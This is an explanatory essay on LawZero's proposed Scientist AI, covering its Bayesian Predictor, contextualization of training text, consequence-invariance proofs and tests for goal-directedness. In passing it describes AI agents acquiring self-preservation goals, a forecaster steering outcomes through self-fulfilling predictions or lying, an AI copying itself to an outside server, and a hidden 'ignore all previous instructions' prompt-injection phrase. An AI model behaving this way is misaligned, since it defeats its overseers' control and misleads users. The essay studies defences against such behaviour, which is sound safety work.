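# Scientist AI: having no goals and being accurate as two separate claims

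## How a scientist AI turns data into probabilities

A scientist AI is a proposed AI system that estimates the probability that statements about the world are true and does not pursue outcomes in the world. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads the work on it at LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal. If the system is given the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, it returns a number between 0 and 1, which is 0.05 in the sample output in LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*. A trained neural network called the Predictor, written Q, produces this number. The system's designers want researchers to use it to test hypotheses. They also want it to serve as a guardrail that blocks an action or an answer, often one from a different AI system, when the estimated risk of harm is too high.

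### Prior, likelihood and posterior

The design rests on Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief when evidence arrives. Suppose a family wants to know whether its well is contaminated. The two theories are that the well is contaminated and that it is clean. One in ten wells in the district is contaminated, so before any test the family gives contamination a probability of 0.1, called the prior. The family then dips a test strip in the water, and it turns red. Strips turn red in 90 per cent of contaminated wells and, by false alarm, in 20 per cent of clean ones. These two figures are likelihoods. A likelihood is the probability of the observed data if a given theory is true.

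| Theory | Prior | Likelihood of a red strip | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contaminated | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| Clean | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.67 |

Bayes' rule multiplies prior by likelihood for each theory, then divides by the total (here 0.27) so that the results add up to one:

P(theory | data) = P(theory) × P(data | theory) / P(data)

The updated probabilities are called the posterior. One red strip raises the probability of contamination from 10 to 33 per cent. Contamination is still less likely than not, because clean wells are so common that most red strips are false alarms. If the strips err independently, a second red strip raises the probability to 69 per cent and a third to 91 per cent.

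To predict something new, a Bayesian averages the theories' forecasts, weighting each by that theory's posterior probability. After one red strip, the chance that the next one also turns red is 1/3 × 0.9 + 2/3 × 0.2, or about 43 per cent.

### From a warning about agents to a formal design

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues set out the proposal in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (February 2025). They were worried about the industry's push towards generalist agents, which plan and act across almost every task a person can do. Companies train such systems partly by imitation of human text, which is full of human drives, and partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for results. Either method could give a system goals its makers never chose. They were especially worried about self-preservation, because staying switched on helps with almost any other goal.

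Bengio and colleagues divide agency into affordances (the range of things a system can do), goal-directedness and intelligence. They hold that a system needs all three to pose the danger they describe. They plan to keep the intelligence, limit the affordances to little more than reporting probabilities, and leave out the goals.

The 2025 design has a world model, which generates theories to explain the data, and an inference machine, which answers questions by averaging over those theories. The prior favours short theories, halving a theory's probability for each extra bit needed to write it down, so a theory ten bits longer starts out about a thousand times less probable. The averaging is a safety measure, because ordinary training can leave a network with only one of several explanations that fit the data equally well. If an action is harmless under that explanation, the network's forecast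 leaves out the possible harm. Bengio and colleagues also planned to fine-tune an existing language model as a short-term guardrail and train the full system from scratch later.

Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues gave a non-technical overview of the project in *The Scientist AI* (March 2026). They called the part that gives probabilities an estimator and the part that supplies hypotheses a generator. They emphasized two ideas, contextualization and consequence-invariance. Contextualization rewrites the training text to include the sources of claims. Consequence-invariance keeps feedback about the effects of the system's outputs out of its training. They described development as under way, with much still to do.

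That summer, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) defined the system mathematically, under the names Predictor and Explainer, and gave separate arguments for its accuracy and its safety. The paper reports no experiments. LawZero's announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), states that the safety argument concerns hidden goals in the Predictor itself and does not cover deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes, or any agents that people later build on top of it.

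### From raw text to a released answer

The 2026 pipeline has three stages: ingest, predict and deploy. The ingest stage handles training data that is mostly text. People write to persuade or to entertain, and much of what they write is false. Fornasiere and colleagues imagine an internet flooded with pages declaring the Earth flat. A model that learns to continue such text learns to make the same claim. Their remedy starts from the observation that even when a sentence is false, it is true that a particular source produced it at a particular time. For example, it is true that Ptolemy wrote that the Sun revolves around the Earth, even though he was wrong.

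Contextualization applies this remedy to every record. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues allow two kinds of record. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a program someone has run, or a proven statement. Everything else is recorded as a communication act, which states that a named source said certain words at a certain venue on a certain date. If a neighbour writes to the family that their well water is fine, the dataset records that the neighbour wrote this, but does not record whether the water is fine. This should also weaken a common attack on chatbots, in which a web page contains a hidden order to ignore all previous instructions, because the order enters the system as the fact that somebody wrote those words.

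Bengio and colleagues state what contextualization must achieve but give no algorithm for doing it to an internet's worth of text. They expect occasional errors, which they would handle with wider uncertainty and more frequent abstention. They do not claim protection against an attack on the contextualizing software.

In the second stage every statement becomes a variable that is either true or false. A theory becomes a causal model: a program that computes each variable from its causes plus some random noise. The prior over these models is P₀. Conditioning it on a dataset Dₙ of n records gives the ideal posterior:

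Pₙ(·) = P₀(· | Dₙ)

The posterior is ideal only in the sense that it follows correctly from the prior, the likelihoods and the data. Thin data or a poor prior can still make it wrong about the world. Nobody can compute it exactly, because that would mean summing over every theory and every unstated fact. The Predictor is a neural network that approximates it.

The Predictor takes a statement y and a context x and returns Q(y | x), its estimate of the probability that y is true given x. A language model instead estimates the probability of the next piece of text. The Predictor keeps no memory between queries. Bengio and colleagues require a training objective J, a measure of error that is zero when Q matches Pₙ on every query and positive otherwise. This condition defines the endpoint of training but not how to compute J at scale. They rule out starting from an existing language model, although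 they would count experiments that do so as useful evidence about the approach.

A single pass through the network is quick but, like human intuition, unreliable on unfamiliar questions. For harder questions, a trained model called the Explainer proposes hidden facts that bear on the answer. The Predictor, not the Explainer, assigns the probabilities. Suppose the question is whether the well is contaminated, given one red strip and the neighbour's letter. The Explainer might propose that the neighbour had the water tested. If Q gives that statement a probability of 0.4, and gives contamination a probability of 0.05 if there was a test and 0.3 if there was none, the averaged answer is 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.2. With many hidden facts, there are too many combinations of truth values to average over them all, so the system would average over a random sample. It can give the user the proposed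 facts along with the final probability, as an explanation.

Whenever a record reports that a source made a claim, the Explainer must include the truth of that claim as a hidden fact among its candidate explanations. If a neighbour says the water is fine, for example, Q has to assign a probability to the water being fine as well as to the neighbour saying so. Without this rule, training might only teach the network to imitate its sources by learning who tends to say what.

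One fact can also explain many records. For example, the fact that a compound is poisonous would explain laboratory reports, warning labels and news stories in several languages. Bengio and colleagues therefore expect such shared facts to dominate the posterior. This is plausible, and they call it an assumption that the system's builders should test.

The last stage is the scaffold, which is ordinary, inspectable code that calls the Predictor and determines what to release. It also uses the Predictor as a guardrail, withholding an answer when releasing it would add too much to the estimated risk of a harm the designers have named. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a certain procedure would yield at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55 per cent chance that the procedure would succeed and a 30 per cent chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm,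 so the user receives the symbol "noprediction" instead of a number. The same inspectable code controls searches and tool use.

### Sampling theories in proportion to prior times likelihood

The 2025 proposal instead uses a sampler, a network that generates theories with frequencies matching their posterior probabilities. The leading candidate is the generative flow network, or GFlowNet, which builds an object piece by piece and is trained to produce each object with probability proportional to a reward. If the reward is the prior times the likelihood, the network samples from the posterior.

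With a sampler, no one has to compute the total in Bayes' rule. The two products for the well were 0.09 and 0.18, so a sampler that draws "clean" twice as often as "contaminated" has the posterior right without adding them up. This saves no work with two theories, but it matters when there are more theories than anyone could list, because the total then can't be computed. Reinforcement learning that simply maximised the same reward would instead learn to output "clean" every time.

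In 2025 Bengio and colleagues acknowledged that researchers had tried these methods only on domain-specific theories short enough for a fairly small network to generate. A sampler can also miss a good theory if it never comes across that theory, or a similar one, in training.

Hu, Jain and colleagues, including Bengio, had already applied the technique to language models in *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023). Their "theories" are stretches of text Z that connect a beginning X to an ending Y. In one example, X is "The cat was hungry", Y is "Now the cat is sleepy, not hungry", and the hidden middle Z is "She ate a mouse". The prior and likelihood that determine the posterior over Z both come from one language model. The prior is the probability the model gives to Z after X, and the likelihood is the probability it gives to Y after X and Z.

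Although multiplying the two for a single candidate is easy, drawing candidates from the posterior is hard, because a language model writes from left to right and the right choice of Z depends on the ending that follows it. So Hu and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of the model with a GFlowNet objective, using the product as the reward.

A toy test shows how GFlowNet training differs from reward maximisation. When the researchers prompted GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, for uniformly random integers up to 100, it produced some numbers far more often than others. Reinforcement learning with the same reward for every valid number taught it to produce valid numbers but left the skew in place. With GFlowNet training, the divergence from a uniform distribution fell from 3.37 to about 0.0001, where zero is a perfect match.

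The GFlowNet method also did well on arithmetic with a simple calculator, where Z is the working and Y the result. Training covered expressions with three or four numbers. On new four-number expressions, the method got 75 per cent right, compared with 20 per cent for ordinary supervised fine-tuning and 14 per cent for reinforcement learning. On five-number expressions, it got 41 per cent right, compared with 13 per cent for supervised fine-tuning and 6 per cent for reinforcement learning. The advantage was smaller in classifying film-review text as objective or subjective. With ten labelled examples, the method got 71 per cent right and supervised fine-tuning got 64 per cent, but with fifty examples the method got 88 per cent and supervised fine-tuning got 90 per cent.

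These are good results for sampling from a posterior that a language model defines, but they don't show that the posterior is right. Hu and colleagues say clearly that their method improves inference without changing the model's knowledge, so it doesn't fix hallucination or miscalibration. Another problem is that a language model's likelihood is the probability of a string of words, while a scientist AI needs the probability of an event, which people can describe in countless ways. The 2025 proposal requires keeping these two probabilities separate.

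In the 2026 paper, each causal model fixes how probable the data are, the posterior follows by conditioning, and the Predictor trains only towards that posterior. There is no separate learned likelihood, which would come from a trained model and could therefore be wrong. A design that takes its likelihood from a trained network, such as a language model, trains towards a different target, called the learned-likelihood posterior. Suppose the network wrongly puts the false-alarm rate of the test strips at 60 per cent instead of 20. The product for the clean well rises from 0.18 to 0.54, and the probability of contamination after one red strip falls from one in three to one in seven. A flawless sampler would now report one in seven, and further training would only bring an imperfect sampler closer to that figure.

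The 2025 proposal is itself partly in this position, because it lets the inference machine estimate the likelihoods. Bengio and colleagues expect that theories requiring a lot of computation, such as quantum physics applied to large molecules, will seem to fit the data worse than they do and will lose probability to approximations from chemistry that require less. The 2026 paper avoids the issue by defining its target exactly, but it still lists efficient approximation of the posterior as an open problem, and developers may well use a learned likelihood to solve it.

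The safety case for a scientist AI consists of two claims about the Predictor. The non-agency claim is that the Predictor has no goals, so the effects an answer would have do not influence which answer it gives. The accuracy claim is that its answers are reliable enough for how people use them, especially as a guardrail.

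## The claim that the system has no goals

The non-agency claim is about why the Predictor gives one answer rather than another. Suppose someone asks how likely a bank is to fail this month, and publishing a high probability would start a run on it. A good forecast has to allow for the run, which affects whether the bank fails. The claim rules out a Predictor that gives the high probability because it favours the bank's failure. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor disinterested when it has no stake in the outcomes its predictions bring about. Its answers depend on the prior, the class of theories and the data, not on any ranking of the answers' effects.

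### Five things that could have goals

The claim that a scientist AI has no goals could be about any of five things, and evidence about one often doesn't settle the others.

| Subject of the claim | What having no goals means | How a goal could still enter |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal posterior | The probabilities follow from the prior and the data | Someone builds the prior or picks the data to favour an outcome |
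| Training objective | The error score ignores what the answers cause | Developers choose between trained versions by their effects |
| Training process | No step of training rewards effects | A particular run produces a goal-directed network by accident |
| Trained network | The answers it gives do not lean towards any outcome | The surrounding code uses the answers to pursue a goal |
| Deployed system | Predictor and scaffold together pursue nothing | People act on honest answers for ends of their own |

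The claim is easiest to defend for the posterior, which is a mathematical function fixed by the choice of prior and dataset. It has no policy for what to report beyond the probabilities, and it can give weight to theories that involve a malicious agent without being one. But developers will run only a network that approximates the posterior, and the ways the network differs from it could reflect a goal.

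When people choose between trained networks, the training process can select for something the objective doesn't measure. Bengio and colleagues define the training process as a probability distribution over whole training runs, which differ in their starting weights, data sampling and update noise. Their conditions on the process also cover the rule for deciding which saved version to keep. For example, a company might train ten Predictors with an objective that measures only error on old records, put each one into service for a week, and keep the one whose users came back most often. The company would then have selected a Predictor for its effect on people.

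Even a training process designed not to produce goals might produce a network that has them in a given run. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that a randomly initialised network has no goals, because pursuing one in a complex world takes many coordinated choices, which are unlikely to arise by chance. They argue that the intended result of training, a disinterested forecaster, has no goals either. The difficulty they identify is that the network might acquire goals during training. For example, it could develop an inner optimizer, a search process inside the weights that works towards an end the training objective never rewarded.

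The deployed system openly pursues ends. The guardrail withholds an answer because of what the answer would cause. The scaffold can also call an untrusted agent, and Bengio and colleagues accept that the whole system may then be agentic even if the Predictor is not. Sometimes the scaffold must choose between equally accurate predictions, as when publishing 30 per cent would make 30 per cent correct and publishing 70 per cent would make 70 per cent correct. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest a rule that ignores consequences, such as picking the prediction that commits least about the future. The later paper lets the scaffold pick the safer prediction, under explicit and audited criteria.

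It is equally risky to conclude that a network is harmless because the system it belongs to is harmless. A network does no damage if nobody reads its answers, whatever is in its weights.

In 2025 Bengio and colleagues had already proposed several safeguards, which apply to different rows of the table. For training, they proposed an objective that does not depend on interaction with the world and has a single best solution. To remove self-fulfilling forecasts, they proposed asking the scientist AI for forecasts about an imagined world in which it does not exist or has no influence. This works only if the trained network faithfully answers the question about the imagined world, and Fornasiere and colleagues describe getting accurate answers to such counterfactual questions as an open problem.

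### Agency by degrees

LawZero divides agency into affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence, each a matter of degree, and calls an entity agentic to the extent that it scores high on all three. A scale that can only display a weight has far narrower affordances than a language model that can send email and run code. The claim that Scientist AI is non-agentic concerns its goal-directedness.

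Fornasiere and colleagues define a goal-directed agent as one that breaks a symmetry between outcomes by preferring one to another, all else being equal. A preference needs an alternative, such as the goal's negation. A chess engine, for example, prefers winning to losing. In their view, a classifier trained with the ordinary log-likelihood score has no preference, because the score follows naturally from making observations, but it would have one if its designers put double weight on one class.

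The contaminated well shows what doubling the weight does. After one red test strip the probability of contamination is one in three. If training counts the contaminated class double, the answer with the lowest error score becomes one in two:

(2 × 1/3) / (2 × 1/3 + 2/3) = 1/2

A cautious engineer might want that answer, but it is no longer the probability that the evidence supports. Slanting the answer this way is also a very mild goal, since the classifier does nothing to change the water or the family. The symmetry test is therefore strict enough to catch slanted reporting as well as attempts to steer the world. Its result depends on which outcomes count as equal to begin with.

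Whether a language model has goals can depend on whether the claim is about the predictive model or its behavior when generating text. Fornasiere and colleagues hold that a model of the distribution of text in its corpus is not goal-directed as a predictive model. But when someone samples text from it in a context that sets a goal, the same model, with the same weights, often behaves like an agent, because it imitates people, who are agents.

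### Two other tests for goals

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) counts something as an agent if it would change how it acts if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks water well, but it would not change if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent. A thermostat is not an agent either, because it would go on operating the heater as before even if someone altered the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change, so the thermostat together with its design process does count as an agent. Likewise, in reinforcement learning, the training process is an agent, but the learned policy, once frozen, generally is not.

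A frozen Predictor would pass this test, but so would most frozen networks, including dangerous ones. The test is more informative when applied to training, to check whether training would have produced different answers if those answers had had different effects.

Kenton and colleagues apply their method to a common design in reinforcement learning, in which a "critic" forecasts the reward of each action and an "actor" uses the forecasts to choose actions. Their method classifies the critic as an agent whose utility is the negative squared error of its forecast. By the same reasoning, a process that trains a Predictor to reduce its error is an agent with respect to the error score. The non-agency claim therefore has to mean that the Predictor has no goals about the world beyond the score. In the actor-critic design, the goal of forecasting accurately is tied to a goal about the world, because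 the reward depends on the action and the action depends on the forecast, so the pair as a whole is trying to influence the reward. A Predictor trained on a fixed dataset cannot improve its score by influencing what it predicts, because its answers cannot change the data.

The same paper shows that a training signal can depend on the world even when it appears not to. An earlier proposal was to reward content recommenders for the clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of actual clicks, so that they would gain nothing by shifting people's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers usually fit such a model to past behaviour. If people had reacted differently to recommended content, the model would have been different, and so would the trained recommender. The recommender would therefore adapt to how its content changes people, which the original diagram of the system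 does not show.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a second, graded test, which measures how well the hypothesis that a system is optimising some utility function predicts its behaviour. In the paper's example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves left or right. For each level of success the mouse could have, the test takes the most random behaviour that reaches that level. It then finds which of these behaviours best predicts the mouse's actual moves, and subtracts the score of a fair-coin guess from that behaviour's score. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time scores −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19, in natural-log units. A mouse that always goes towards it scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and so does one that always runs away, since its behaviour is just as far from chance.

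In a small grid world, the researchers made a good policy act at random for a growing share of its moves. The score, taken over all the utility functions they considered, fell from 26.1 when 10 per cent of moves were random to about 0.09 when 90 per cent were. When they widened the target region from one square to four, the score with respect to the stated reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because success at an easy task is weak evidence that the policy is aiming at it.

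MacDermott and colleagues prove that the measure is zero for any outcome the system cannot affect. A Predictor in a sealed test, where nobody acts on its answers, would therefore score zero for every outside outcome, whatever it might do after release. The score also depends on which variables are chosen. Any deterministic system scores the maximum with respect to its own outputs, and a system can score misleadingly low if it pursues something nobody thought to measure. They treat a low score as a lack of evidence for a goal, which is weaker than evidence that the system has no goal.

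The well example shows how the tests differ. Suppose that a Predictor reports "contaminated" exactly when the water is contaminated, and that the family treats the water exactly when it hears this. We could then predict every answer by assuming that the Predictor is trying to get the family to treat its water when necessary. The honest Predictor therefore scores 0.69 for that goal on MacDermott and colleagues' measure, the same as the perfect mouse. Now suppose that the family distrusts the system and does the opposite of what it suggests. An honest Predictor would give the same answers as before, but one that cared about the family's health would start to lie. Kenton and colleagues' test separates the two because it varies the effects of the answers. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that such interventions could distinguish true goals from spurious ones.

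### Shuffling the future

In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues express the idea of a broken symmetry mathematically. They first divide all variables into past and future. The past contains the dataset and anything that could have caused it under some causal model. The future contains everything else, including the answers the system will release.

A consequence shuffle, written σ, is a one-to-one rearrangement of possible worlds. It has to meet two conditions:

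- Every world keeps its past.
- Every event keeps its prior probability, so P₀(σE) = P₀(E) for each event E.

Suppose a village council will toss a fair coin in 2030 to choose between an eastern and a western site for a new well. One shuffle reverses the result of the toss and everything that follows from it, so each world with an eastern well changes places with a world that has a western one. Few shuffles are this simple, because a shuffle has to preserve the logic of the whole world, and swapping a statement with its negation usually doesn't work. Many shuffles are still guaranteed to exist, because the model represents future chance as independent fair coin flips, and reversing any set of these flips leaves the prior unchanged.

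A shuffle also acts on statements. If y is "the eastern site gets the well", then σy is "the western site gets the well". Applying σ to a Predictor gives a shuffled Predictor, σQ, which answers each question as Q would answer the shuffled question. Bengio and colleagues then define consequence-invariance for three different things, in each case for every shuffle σ:

- A Predictor is consequence-invariant if Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx) for every question whose shuffled version it can also answer.
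- A training objective is consequence-invariant if J(Q) = J(σQ), so that a Predictor and its shuffled version have the same error.
- A training process is consequence-invariant if a step from one Predictor to the next is exactly as likely as the step between their shuffled versions.

A Predictor that gives the eastern site 60 per cent and the western site 40 per cent violates the first condition. If the past already determines the result, for example because the council has signed a contract for the eastern site, no shuffle changes the result and the condition does not constrain the prediction.

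The main result is Proposition 5.3, which states that the ideal posterior is consequence-invariant. The proof takes a few lines:

- By definition, Pₙ(σy | σx) = P₀(σy | σx, Dₙ).
- The dataset lies in the past, so the shuffle leaves it alone, and σDₙ can replace Dₙ.
- Written as a ratio, the probability is P₀(σ(x ∧ y ∧ Dₙ)) / P₀(σ(x ∧ Dₙ)), where ∧ means "and".
- The shuffle preserves prior probabilities, so this equals P₀(x ∧ y ∧ Dₙ) / P₀(x ∧ Dₙ).
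- That ratio is P₀(y | x, Dₙ), which is Pₙ(y | x).

The proof is sound and assumes very little. It does not require the prior to be fair. If someone built a prior that gave the eastern site 60 per cent, swapping the sites would no longer preserve the prior, so the swap would not count as a shuffle. The posterior could then favour the eastern site and still be consequence-invariant. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the property gives neutrality only to the extent that the prior is even. They intend the prior to be broad and to favour short descriptions, and they exclude deliberately engineered priors and datasets from their argument.

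Proposition 5.3 also applies only to the posterior. A randomly initialised network will almost certainly fail the invariance condition, and a partly trained one can fail it through lopsided errors. A network that gives the same answer to everything satisfies it. Bengio and colleagues therefore require invariance of the objective and the training process (Requirement 5.4), not of the network at each step.

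If the training process is invariant and the starting distribution is symmetric, training is as likely to produce a Predictor that leans east as one that leans west. Any single run could still produce a Predictor that leans one way. Bengio and colleagues need further assumptions to show that dangerous leanings are rare.

### A random walk that follows its forecast

Their Example 5.6 shows what invariance can prevent. A marker starts at zero on a number line and moves one step right or left at each tick. Before each step the Predictor announces the probability that the marker will go right, given its current position. The world then follows the forecast: the marker goes right with the announced probability, as long as this is between 1/4 and 3/4. Announcements outside that range count as the nearer limit. (The inequality printed in the paper runs the other way, but the forecasts confirm themselves,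 as its authors intend, only in this version.)

Any probability the Predictor announces within the range becomes correct because it was announced. Many announcements would therefore be accurate, and the Predictor could steer the marker by choosing among them. For example, it could move the marker to position 5 and keep it there by announcing a high probability of "right" whenever the marker is below 5 and a low one whenever it is above.

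The relevant shuffle is a mirror. It reverses all the future coin flips and replaces each announced probability q with 1 − q, so that every step right becomes a step left. This preserves the prior if the prior treats all possible announcements as equally likely, which Bengio and colleagues assume. A consequence-invariant Predictor must then satisfy

Q(right | z) = 1 − Q(right | −z)

for every position z. If it announces 0.7 at position 3, it must announce 0.3 at position −3, and at zero it must announce exactly 0.5. The steering plan fails on both counts. Since −3, 0 and 3 are all below 5, it needs a high probability of "right" at each of them. No consequence-invariant Predictor can carry it out.

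The paper states two limits on this result. First, it does not rule out a Predictor that pushes towards a target the mirror leaves in place. A Predictor that always pushes the marker towards zero might announce 0.3 at position 3 and 0.7 at position −3, which satisfies the equation. A Predictor that always pushes the marker away from zero, announcing 0.7 at 3 and 0.3 at −3, also satisfies it. If the harm were a marker far from zero on either side, the mirror symmetry would not prevent the Predictor from causing it.

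More symmetry gives more protection. In a companion example, the marker moves around a ring, and a random offset after deployment makes every starting place equally likely. Shuffles can then rotate the ring by any amount, so an invariant Predictor cannot drive the marker towards any particular place. This example needs no assumption about which announcements are likely, because the shuffles change only the coin flips.

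The other limit is that the example may not extend to real harms. The protection grows with the number of shuffles that map an event to a separate counterpart, and that counterpart must be expressible in the Predictor's bounded query language. For position 5, the counterpart is position −5. For a harm such as an AI system copying itself to an outside server, the counterpart is much less obvious. Bengio and colleagues call this a critical caveat and do not analyse it, though they expect protection wherever the world has a genuine symmetry that natural language can describe.

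### A rule for training signals and a symmetry of training

Requirement 3.36, an informal companion to Requirement 5.4, applies to the objective, the update rule and the rule for choosing between saved versions. None of them may reward, penalise, rank or select a Predictor because of the real, predicted or desired consequences of deploying its answers. This would forbid the company in the earlier example from keeping the Predictor that brought users back.

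The rule still allows training on questions about consequences. A Predictor can learn to estimate whether releasing a recipe would lead to a poisoning, and training can penalise it when its estimate differs from the posterior. Developers may also record what happened after deployment and add it as ordinary evidence to a larger dataset for a later training run.

Bengio and colleagues sketch an objective that would satisfy the informal rule. It has one part for explaining the data and another for forecasting the future. Between them, a standard device called a "stop-gradient" lets the forecasts use the explanations but keeps forecast errors from changing the explanations. What an account of the past implies about the future therefore cannot affect whether the network learns it.

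They argue that an objective which rewards consequences would also break the formal symmetry. Suppose two forecasters are equally good, but deploying the first makes the eastern well more likely and deploying the second makes the western well more likely. The objective gives the first a lower error because its designer wants the eastern well. The shuffle swaps the two effects, so the same objective must now give the lower error to the shuffled version of the second. An invariant objective would keep both scores the same after the shuffle and give the lower error to the shuffled version of the first, so this objective can't be invariant.

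This is an informal argument about a typical kind of violation, and Bengio and colleagues call it a claim, not a theorem. It requires a shuffle that swaps the favoured outcome with another. An objective that rewarded Predictors for keeping the marker near zero would plainly violate Requirement 3.36, but the mirror would not reveal the violation. Some other rearrangement of the coin flips might, and the argument relies on the assumption that one always does.

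An objective can also satisfy the informal rule but fail the formal one. Suppose the training set asks twice as many questions about the eastern site as about the western site. The objective still doesn't reward consequences, but errors about the east now count for more, so a Predictor and its shuffled version can receive different scores. Bengio and colleagues guard against this by requiring each question to appear as often as its shuffled counterpart, and they write that this would satisfy Requirement 5.4 automatically. This clearly helps with the objective, but the training process is a harder case, because updates act on a network's weights, and a network may learn a short, familiar question faster than its long, strange counterpart.

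Developers can check Requirement 3.36 by reading the training code and the procedure for choosing versions. Requirement 5.4 is much harder to certify from a system's behaviour, because to find a violation, they must first find a shuffle that moves the relevant events. Bengio and colleagues call it a strong requirement that they may eventually want to relax. They have not yet analysed whether the stop-gradient design meets it, and they leave the exact relationship between the two requirements to future work.

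## The claim that its answers are accurate enough

Suppose the family's test strip turns red and the Predictor returns a probability of 0.10 that the well is contaminated. Whether 0.10 is accurate depends on what it is compared with.

### Four gaps between an answer and the truth

The developers of this Predictor used the learned likelihood, which puts the strips' false-alarm rate at 60 per cent instead of 20, so training pushes the answer towards 0.14, though it has not quite reached that figure. The ideal posterior is 0.33, but that is out of date too, because it relies on a survey that found one well in ten contaminated. Floods have since raised the share to three in ten, so 66 per cent of the wells that now turn a strip red are contaminated. The family also wants to know whether the water is safe to drink, but the survey and the strips detect only bacteria, and a well without bacteria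 can still contain arsenic.

| Comparison | In the example | What narrows the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Network's output and its training target | 0.10 and 0.14 | More computing power |
| Training target and ideal posterior | 0.14 and 0.33 | A better likelihood |
| Ideal posterior and the world | 0.33 and 0.66 | More or better data |
| Meaning the system gives a sentence and meaning the user intended | "Contains bacteria" and "unsafe to drink" | Evidence that separates the two meanings |

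More computing power closes only the gap between the network's output and its training target. In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues plan to train the inference machine, a neural network, on examples that the world model generates. Developers can produce as many of these as their computing power allows, so a shortage of real data does not limit how closely the network matches its target. Bengio and colleagues call the remaining error "computational uncertainty", to distinguish it from uncertainty due to missing evidence. For example, whether a particular thousand-digit number is prime follows from the rules of arithmetic, so the ideal probability is 0 or 1. A network that has not done the calculation might reasonably return 1 in 2,300, the share of primes among numbers of that size.

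Even with a lot of computing power, the system may miss a good theory. Bengio and colleagues compare the search for theories to exploring a mountain range with only an altimeter. The explorer may find a mountain but get its shape slightly wrong. To handle errors of this kind, they would put confidence intervals around the probabilities and block actions at a lower threshold. The explorer may also miss a mountain altogether, which corresponds to missing a theory. To address this, they would give the system every theory that human scientists have proposed, but that does not help with a theory nobody has thought of.

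More records bring the ideal posterior closer to the true probabilities only if they are relevant. A thousand more survey results from before the floods would barely change the family's figure. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues write P* for the true probabilities and require the growing dataset to become, in the limit, as informative about the world's causal structure as everything observable could be. Some facts stay uncertain even then. They class people's intentions, thoughts and beliefs as unobservable, so the system can only infer how probable these are. This matters for a guardrail because the danger in an order for chemicals often depends on what the buyer plans to do with them.

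Neither remedy reliably corrects a wrong likelihood. A second red strip would raise the ideal posterior to 0.69 but the posterior computed from the learned likelihood only to 0.20, so the gap between them would grow.

A wrong meaning can be just as persistent. If bacteria and arsenic always occurred together in the district, "contains bacteria" and "unsafe to drink" would fit every record equally well. Neither more computing power nor more records of the same kind would separate them. They would differ only once somebody chlorinated a well, which kills bacteria but leaves arsenic. Bengio and colleagues expect varied data to prevent most such confusions, because a statement's probability has to be consistent with measurements and with the probabilities of its paraphrases, translations and contradictions. They recommend testing this, for example by checking whether a sentence and its translation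 get the same probability.

### What the 2026 paper means by caution and accuracy

Bengio and colleagues are especially concerned about confident answers that the evidence does not support. Their Definition 4.2 makes this precise. For a number ρ between 0 and 1, a query is a failure of caution if either of these conditions holds:

- Q(y | x) > 1 − ρ/2 and Pₙ(y | x) < 1 − ρ
- Q(y | x) < ρ/2 and Pₙ(y | x) > ρ

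With ρ = 0.02, for example, the Predictor fails if it returns less than 0.01 when the ideal posterior is above 0.02. The Predictors from successive stages of training are ρ-epistemically cautious if the share of failures among the queries they receive tends to zero as training continues. They are epistemically cautious if this is true for every ρ.

This definition is lenient. Whatever the value of ρ, a low answer counts as a failure only if the ideal posterior is more than twice as high, so an answer of 0.3 is never a failure when the ideal posterior is 0.55. A Predictor that returned 0.5 for every question would have no failures, because it would never be confident.

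Caution is therefore only one of three conditions in Definition 4.8. An accurate Predictor must also approach Pₙ and have semantic coverage. Semantic coverage means that the Predictor does not confidently rule out the intended reading of a statement unless the data logically require it. For example, if it is unclear whether "contaminated" includes arsenic, the Predictor must give some weight to both readings.

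None of the three conditions compares the Predictor with P*. A Predictor that returned 0.33 in the flooded district could therefore be accurate by this definition, although the true figure is 0.66. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems do not establish whether the ideal posterior recognises the relevant hazards. The accuracy claim depends on its doing so, because a family deciding whether to drink the water needs a roughly correct answer.

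### What the accuracy case assumes

The case for accuracy has three main premises:

- **Convergence on deployment queries (Assumption 4.13).** There is an error margin δₜ that shrinks to zero as training continues. The share of deployment queries on which Q differs from Pₙ by more than this margin also shrinks to zero.
- **Adequate semantics (Assumption 4.11).** With enough contextualized data and computation, the Predictor has semantic coverage for the kinds of statement that matter.
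- **A model class that contains the truth (Requirement 3.11).** At least one causal model in the class is correct, in the sense that conditioning the prior on it gives P*.

Most of the argument depends on convergence. A query can be a failure of caution only if Q and Pₙ differ by more than ρ/2. Assumption 4.13 makes differences that large vanishingly rare, so the failures become vanishingly rare too. The proof is correct, but it does little more than restate the assumption. The main support for the assumption is that Pₙ is the training objective's only minimum, which does not show that training will reach it. The assumption is also about the questions people ask after release, and a network could match Pₙ closely on its training questions but be far off on a kind of question that only users ask.

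One reason to expect a Scientist AI to interpret sentences as intended is that existing language models already handle meaning well. Bengio and colleagues accept that this is not enough, since a model can use a sentence fluently without attaching the intended meaning to it. They treat this expectation as an assumption to test in a working system.

The argument for the third premise is that theories are written in a broad language, which includes natural language, mathematics and computer code of any length, and so can express every known scientific model. That is a good reason to expect the class of theories to be wide enough. But because the prior favours short theories, a correct theory that takes 30 more bits to write than a mistaken one becomes equally probable only once the data favour it by about a billion to one.

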